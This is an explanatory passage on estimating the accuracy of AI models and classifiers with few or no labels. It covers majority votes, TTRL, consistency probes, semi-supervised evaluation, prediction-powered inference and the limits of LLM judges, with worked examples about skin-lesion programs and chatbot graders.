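Reversing the rule's answers on the 35 expert-level questions gave an accuracy of 80%. The researchers conclude that the rule's signal was inversely related to the truth. But majority votes within single models were right on only 9% to 29% of these questions, so reversing those votes would have worked about as well. The questions come from Humanity's Last Exam, whose creators screened out questions that leading models could answer, so reversing almost any popular answer would do well on them. On the other datasets, the reversed rule did no better than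 chance.

The surprisingly popular rule needs a minority of models that answer correctly and predict that the others will answer incorrectly. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found little sign of such a minority. They suggest using predictions of agreement to flag questions that need checking, rather than to choose answers.

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) scores a model's answer by how much it helps another model predict a third model's answer, and reports that this method is effective and resists deception. The method still depends on the other models having some independent access to the truth. If they all share a misconception, stating it may be the best way to help predict their answers.

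### Training on the majority answer

In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used majority votes to train a model on questions without labels. The model writes 64 answers to each question, and training rewards those that match the most common answer. This makes the model more likely to give similar answers in future.

Training on majority answers raised the accuracy of one small model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, from 12.9% to 40.2% on a set of maths contest problems (AIME 2024) and from 46.7% to 83.4% on another set (MATH-500). On graduate-level science questions, its accuracy fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. Training on the true labels of MATH-500 gave only slightly better results than training on majority answers.

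On the contest problems, the majority answer was at first right only 37% of the time, but 92% of the rewards were correct. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". For example, 10 of 64 answers might give the same wrong number, while 4 are right and the other 50 are scattered wrong answers. The majority answer is then wrong, but the 50 scattered answers correctly get no reward, so 78% of the rewards are right.

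This doesn't fully explain why the training works. In the example, the training still rewards only a wrong answer and gives the four right answers nothing. Rewarding none of the answers would be correct for 60 of the 64, or 94%, but the model would learn nothing.

Some of the improvement may have come from learning to finish answers properly. Before training, a smaller version of the model scored 25.9% on the easiest of MATH-500's five difficulty levels and 22.3% on the hardest, so difficulty was apparently not its main problem. Training raised its score on the easiest level to 71.2% and cut its average answer from about 2,300 tokens (words or pieces of words) to about 600. Long answers could have hit the 3,072-token limit before reaching a result.

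According to *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026), rewards that a model generates for itself sharpen its existing preferences. This helps if the model tends to be confident when it is right. If it is confidently wrong, more training can strengthen the mistake. But the paper found that training on small, specialised datasets could avoid a collapse in performance even then.

Researchers have since tried to limit the damage from unreliable votes. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards a majority answer only if the agreement is strong, and uses the votes to rule out unlikely answers. Wang and colleagues make training more cautious when the vote is close, and their method matched or beat the best existing one in 24 of 30 comparisons. Both approaches address weak majorities, so a wrong answer with a strong majority would still be accepted.

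### Finding truth by consistency

A different approach looks for signs of truth inside a model instead of counting its answers. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced contrast-consistent search. For a question such as "Are cats mammals?", it gives the model one text ending in "yes" and another ending in "no". It then trains a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, to give each text a probability of being true. If p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities for "yes" and "no", the training minimises

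(p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)².

The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is zero if either probability is 0. The idea was that few features of a model's activity other than truth would satisfy both conditions.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes/no feature of the questions satisfies them. Take any such feature, for example whether a question has more than ten words. Let h be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't, and set p₊ = h and p₋ = 1 − h. The first term becomes

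(h − (1 − (1 − h)))² = 0.

The second term is also zero because either h or 1 − h is 0. This probe has a perfect score, although it only measures the length of the question.

The theorem doesn't show that training will find such a probe, or that a simple probe could extract every feature from the model's activity. Farquhar and colleagues tested this with movie reviews. Probes normally learned whether a review was positive or negative. When the researchers added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each text, the probes' accuracy fell to about 50%, and many learned to distinguish the two words perfectly. When the text included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes learned to predict her opinion instead.

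Even a probe that separates true statements from false ones doesn't show which group is which. This is another case of the swapped-label problem, and the researchers used labels to choose the direction.

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) had more success in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* by searching for a coherent set of labels. A set scores higher when the model can predict each label from the other labelled examples, and lower when labels contradict each other, such as when two different answers to a maths problem are both labelled correct. The researchers then train the model on the best set they find.

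This worked as well as training on the correct labels for judging maths solutions and identifying common misconceptions. For judging which chatbot reply was more helpful and harmless, it did better than training on crowdworkers' labels. It reached 80% accuracy at guessing which of two blog posts a man had written, compared with 60% for human annotators. The researchers found the results suspiciously good, so they removed the labels from their files and repeated the work, and one of them replicated it with different code. These checks rule out a leak during the experiment, but the model may still have seen some of the benchmark answers in its original training data.

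The contradiction rules explain only part of this success. If someone reversed every label in the comparison of chatbot replies, "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" would still never both be labelled true. The method favours the right labels because the model has already learned from human writing what "helpful" means. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) proves that this kind of method works when the model's original training has given it a good approximation to the process that produced the data. The paper therefore calls the whole procedure semi-supervised, even though the last stage uses no labels.

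Wen and colleagues also designed a task where the model's original training couldn't help. They asked it which of two poems was better and counted a poem as better if it mentioned the sun. The method did no better than random guessing.

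## How many labels does it take to settle the matter?

The same answers from three programs could arise if their accuracies were 90%, 80% and 70% with independent errors, or if their accuracies were 66%, 62% and 100%. More unlabelled photographs can't show which is true, but a single biopsy usually can if the hospital picks the right lesion.

On 23% of lesions, programs 1 and 2 agree and program 3 differs. Program 3 is wrong on 94% of these lesions in the first world and none in the second. A biopsy showing that program 3 was wrong on one of them rules out the second world. A biopsy showing that it was right is about 16 times as likely in the second world as in the first, and two such results are about 270 times as likely.

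A lesion picked at random from the whole set is less informative, because program 3 is wrong on only 30% of all lesions in the first world. The hospital would need eight random biopsies for a 94% chance of catching at least one mistake.

Estimating an accuracy takes far more labels. For an accuracy a and a margin of error m at 95% confidence, the number of random labels is

n = 1.96² × a(1 − a) / m².

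For a margin of 5 percentage points, estimating accuracy takes 385 labels in the worst case, when the accuracy is 50%, and 246 when it is 80%. A margin of 1 point can take 9,604. Telling the two worlds apart takes fewer labels because predictions under the two worlds are nearly opposite for some lesions, whereas a program that is 80% accurate and one that is 75% accurate give similar results on any small sample.

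Ranking two programs takes an intermediate number of labels. If the hospital only wants to know whether program 1 is more accurate than program 3, it can ignore the lesions on which they agree. In the first world, program 1 is right on 79% of their disagreements, so a majority of 15 labels from those lesions would favour it about 99.5% of the time.

### What a few labels leave open

One biopsy of a lesion on which all three programs agree is almost always enough to tell whether the labels are swapped. When all three agree, they are right 98.8% of the time in the world with independent errors, compared with 1.2% in the swapped world.

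But ruling out each rival world may require labels for a different kind of lesion. Suppose the hospital has ruled out the world where program 3 is always right, leaving one where the programs' errors are independent and one where the majority is always right. More biopsies of lesions where programs 1 and 2 outvote program 3 would barely help, since program 3 is wrong on 94% of them in the first world and 100% in the second. Biopsies of lesions where programs 2 and 3 outvote program 1 would help more, since the majority is right on only about half of them in the first world and all of them in the second.

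Small departures from independence are harder to detect. If the programs' errors are independent, we would expect 6 mistakes among 510 unanimous lesions. If the programs share a blind spot, there might be 30, which would lower each program's accuracy by 2.4 points. Ten biopsies of unanimous lesions would find no mistakes 89% of the time if the errors are independent and 55% of the time if there is a shared blind spot, so finding none would be only weak evidence of independence.

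Even a fair-sized random sample can miss a rare failure. If 1% of lesions are of a kind that every program gets wrong, a random sample of 100 labeled lesions will include none of them 37% of the time. And if a program makes no mistakes on 100 random lesions, its error rate could still be about 3%.

### Semi-supervised model evaluation

Since a few labels work well for ruling out a swap, one strategy is to rely on unlabelled data for the rest of the estimate. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) introduces Semi-Supervised Model Evaluation (SSME), which evaluates several classifiers at once. It uses a mixture model in which the classifiers' scores follow one distribution for malignant lesions and another for benign ones.

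1. Convert each classifier's probability into log odds, which can take any value.
2. Guess the labels of the unlabelled items, using the classifiers' average probability as the chance of each label.
3. Estimate the share of each class and the distribution of scores within it. SSME does this by placing a small bell curve over each item's scores and adding up the curves, with each item weighted by its probability of belonging to the class.
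4. Use Bayes' rule to update the probabilities for the unlabelled items, and return to step 3. Labelled items keep their true labels throughout.
5. Draw labels for the unlabelled items from the final probabilities, calculate the accuracy (or another measure), and average over many draws.

Steps 3 and 4 are expectation-maximisation, as in Dawid and Skene's method, but SSME uses the classifiers' full scores and doesn't assume conditional independence. Dropping that assumption matters because the average correlation between the classifiers ranged from 0.53 to 0.93 in the researchers' binary tasks.

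SSME assumes that the labelled and unlabelled items come from the same distribution. It also assumes that items with similar scores have similar chances of belonging to each class, which can't be checked with unlabelled data. If SSME smooths the scores in both classes with bell curves of the same width, the combined distribution of scores is the same however the items are divided between the classes. In that case, each round replaces an unlabelled item's class probability with a weighted average over items with similar scores, and the result depends on the labels and the starting guess.

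The researchers prove an error bound for a simpler method in a simpler setting. There are two equally common classes, and the scores of d classifiers follow normal distributions around a different centre for each class, with no correlation within a class. The method uses nᵤ unlabelled items to find the two clusters and nₗ labels only to decide which cluster is which. If D is the distance between the centres and nᵤ is large enough, then with probability 1 − p the error in estimating that distance is at most a constant times

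(1/p) × [√(d / (D² × nᵤ)) + D × exp(−½ × nₗ × D² × r²)],

where r approaches 1 as nᵤ grows. The first term shrinks slowly with more unlabelled data, and the second shrinks exponentially with more labels. For D = 2 and r close to 1, each extra label divides the second term by about 7.4. To translate this into accuracy, take a classifier whose own scores have centres 2 apart, which makes it 84.1% accurate. Underestimating that distance by 0.2 would give an estimate of 81.6%.

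The bound explains why 20 labels could be enough when the model is right. It doesn't apply when the model is wrong, and it assumes conditional independence, which SSME does not.

Shanmugam and colleagues tested SSME with 20, 50 or 100 labelled items and 1,000 unlabelled ones. The tasks included predicting emergency patients' outcomes, detecting toxic comments and identifying molecules that inhibit the SARS coronavirus. The table gives the error in estimated accuracy, in percentage points, averaged over 50 random splits of the data.

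| Task | 20 labels alone | SSME with 20 | 100 labels alone | SSME with 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Critical outcome | 5.2 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 0.8 |
| Return to emergency department | 5.1 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Hospital admission | 7.3 | 1.9 | 3.6 | 1.5 |
| SARS coronavirus inhibition | 6.1 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Toxic comments | 6.0 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.1 |

Across these tasks and four performance measures, SSME with 20 labels reduced the error by a factor of 5.1 compared with using the labels alone. The next best method reduced it by a factor of 2.4. For classifiers built from language models, which sorted news articles and pairs of sentences, SSME reduced the error by a factor of 2.3.

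The largest gain in the table is partly an artefact of how the labelled samples were chosen. Only about 3% of patients return to the emergency department, but the researchers made sure every labelled sample included at least one who did. A classifier that always predicts "no return" would therefore score at most 95% on 20 labels, although the classifiers' true accuracy was 97.7%.

On molecules, SSME's error stayed at 2.3 or 2.4 points whether it had 20, 50 or 100 labels. With 100 labels, an estimate from the labels alone had a slightly lower error. SSME's error probably comes from its model, since more labels didn't reduce it.

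### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) uses a program's predictions on a large unlabelled set, then corrects their average error with a small random sample of labelled items. This keeps the guarantee that labelling a random sample provides. Survey statisticians have long used similar estimators.

Let f be the prediction and y the truth. With N unlabelled items and n labelled ones, the estimate of the average of y is

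(average of f over the N items) + (average of y − f over the n items).

On average, the second part cancels the bias in the first, however bad the predictions are. The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(variance of (y − f) / n + variance of f / N).

Suppose a chatbot answers 10,000 questions and a second language model, the judge, accepts 80% of the answers. Experts mark another 200 answers, picked at random.

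| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer is right | 140 | 4 | 144 |
| Answer is wrong | 24 | 32 | 56 |
| Total | 164 | 36 | 200 |

The judge accepts 82% of these answers, but only 72% are right, so it overrates the chatbot by 10 points. The corrected estimate is 80% − 10% = 70%, with a margin of 5.1 points. The 200 expert labels alone would give 72% with a margin of 6.2 points. The judge's verdicts therefore make 200 labels about as useful as 300 would be alone.

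A poor judge could make this estimate less precise than one from the labels alone. *PPI++*, by Angelopoulos (2023), avoids this by multiplying f by a weight between 0 and 1, where 0 ignores the judge and 1 gives the formula above. In the example, the best weight is about 0.73 and reduces the margin to 4.8 points.

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives a rule of thumb for planning a study. If unlabelled items are plentiful, using predictions reduces the number of labels needed by a fraction equal to the squared correlation between prediction and truth. In the example the squared correlation is 0.40, so a margin of 5 points takes about 185 labels with the judge and 310 without.

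The guarantee requires the labelled items to be a random sample from the same population as the unlabelled ones. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) adds that the predictions must be independent of the data used for the correction. An evaluator who rewrites the instructions until the judge agrees with the 200 expert labels can't then use those labels to measure the judge's bias.

Prediction-powered inference also lacks much of the precision that SSME gets from its model. In Shanmugam and colleagues' tests with 20 labels, a method built on prediction-powered inference had an average error of 5.3 points across the five tasks above, compared with 5.9 for labels alone and 1.5 for SSME.

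### How much can a judge save?

A judge that often agrees with experts may save very few labels. If a chatbot is right 90% of the time, a judge that accepts every answer agrees with the experts 90% of the time but provides no information. If a 90% accurate judge instead catches every wrong answer and rejects some right ones, its verdicts still have a squared correlation of only 0.44 with the truth.

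Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove a general limit on how much a judge can reduce the labels needed for right-or-wrong scoring. If the judge agrees with the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model is right, the squared correlation between its verdicts and the true scores is at most one half. No unbiased method can then cut the number of randomly sampled true labels by more than half, however many verdicts the judge gives. In their tests on exam questions, the reduction exceeded half only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts helped, but did not bring the reduction above half for models better than the judge.

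This is a problem for evaluating the newest models, which may be better than any available judge. But the limit doesn't apply if checking an answer is much easier than producing it.

When evaluators compare two systems, the relevant correlation is between differences in scores. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) apply this to machine translation in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* For each source text, they take the difference between the two systems' human scores and the difference between their automatic scores. The squared correlation of these differences is roughly the share of human labels that the automatic metric saves. A metric that consistently scores the worse translation higher can also save labels, because the correction can reverse its sign. The usual margins of error may be unreliable with small samples, so Gao and colleagues also developed a test that doesn't assume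 a normal distribution.

It is tempting to save more labels by measuring a judge's errors on one model and applying the correction to another. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of right answers from models A and B, but 50% of A's wrong answers and 80% of B's. If A is 80% accurate and B is 70% accurate, the judge accepts 86% of A's answers and 90.5% of B's. Correcting both with the error rates measured on A gives

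- A: (0.86 − 0.5) / (0.95 − 0.5) = 80%
- B: (0.905 − 0.5) / (0.95 − 0.5) = 90%

so the worse model appears 10 points better.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a reversal like this in real data. On biology questions, sharing a correction between two models gave a confident conclusion in the wrong direction. One judge accepted right answers more often than wrong ones, by 38 percentage points for one model but only 9 for the other. Fiedler recommends checking this gap for each model before sharing a correction, which requires some of the labels that sharing was supposed to save.

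### Choosing which items to label

Labeling a random sample of items is wasteful if the judge is reliable on most items and the evaluator knows where it isn't. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) derives the best way to divide a budget between a cheap rater, such as the judge, and an expensive one. An item's chance of getting an expensive label should be proportional to the square root of the cheap rater's expected squared error on it, with that chance capped at 100%.

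Suppose a judge marks 10,000 answers from a model that is 80% accurate. The judge is wrong on 2% of 9,000 easy answers and 30% of 1,000 hard ones, and the budget allows about 400 expert labels. The rule assigns 280 of them to easy answers and 120 to hard ones.

| Method | Margin of error (points) |
| --- | --- |
| 400 random labels, no judge | 3.9 |
| 400 random labels to correct the judge | 2.2 |
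| 280 easy and 120 hard labels to correct the judge | 1.9 |

Hard answers make up 30% of these labels but only 10% of all answers, so a simple average would be wrong. It would put the judge's error rate at 10.4% when the true figure is 4.8%. To correct for this, the evaluator divides each observed error by the item's chance of being labelled. If π is that chance, an item contributes

- f + (y − f)/π if the expert labels it
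- f if the expert doesn't.

Each easy label then stands for about 32 answers and each hard label for about 8. The average of these contributions is an unbiased estimate of the model's accuracy.

The correction works only if every item has a known, nonzero chance of being labeled. A hospital's existing biopsies usually don't meet this condition, because doctors don't record the probability of choosing each lesion. The biopsies that separated the two worlds at the start of this section don't meet it either if the hospital took them all from one pattern of disagreement. These biopsies can rule out a world, but their average doesn't estimate anyone's accuracy.

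The best number of expert labels also depends on their price. If an expert label costs 100 times as much as a judge label and the judge has the error rates in the chatbot example, the best random policy for this estimator has experts label about 15% of answers. If the judge's mean squared error is close to or larger than the variance of the true scores, it is better to spend the whole budget on experts.

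Choosing individual items to label helps most when difficulty varies a lot and the evaluator can predict where the judge will fail. At the start of a project, there may be no labels to learn this from. In Shanmugam and colleagues' comparison, the errors of a method for selecting items barely changed between 20 and 100 labels. With 100 labels, it did worse than labelling randomly chosen items on all five tasks.

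Some evaluations choose each new item based on earlier results, for example by asking people to compare the two chatbots whose ranking is least certain. Most work on prediction-powered evaluation assumes that earlier votes don't affect which items people see next. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) develops a method for ranking chatbots without that assumption.

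### When the human labels are wrong

All these calculations treat the expert labels as correct. An expert who wrongly marks 5% of answers could shift the estimate by up to 5 points, however many labels there are. With 385 labels, that shift is no larger than the sampling error. With 9,604 labels, the sampling error is 1 point at most, so the money for the extra labels would probably have been better spent on more careful marking.

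If the expert's error rates are known, Hanada and Futami's correction removes the bias but makes the estimate noisier. Suppose an expert accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Estimating the accuracy of a model that is right 80% of the time, with a margin of error of 5 points, then takes about 570 of the expert's labels, compared with 246 perfect ones. That figure assumes the evaluator knows the expert's error rates exactly, and that the expert is no more likely to accept one model's wrong answers than another's.

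Where a better reference exists, it is safer to treat the experts as another fallible rater. A hospital could have dermatologists label 2,000 lesions, biopsy a random 200 of them, and use the biopsies to correct for the dermatologists' average error. Dorner and colleagues' limit applies here too, so if the dermatologists are no more accurate than the program, their labels can at best halve the number of biopsies needed.

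For many questions, such as which of two chatbot replies is more helpful, there is no independent test, like a biopsy, to check the answer against. The evaluator can then only compare several people's judgments, and has to assume something about how their errors are related.
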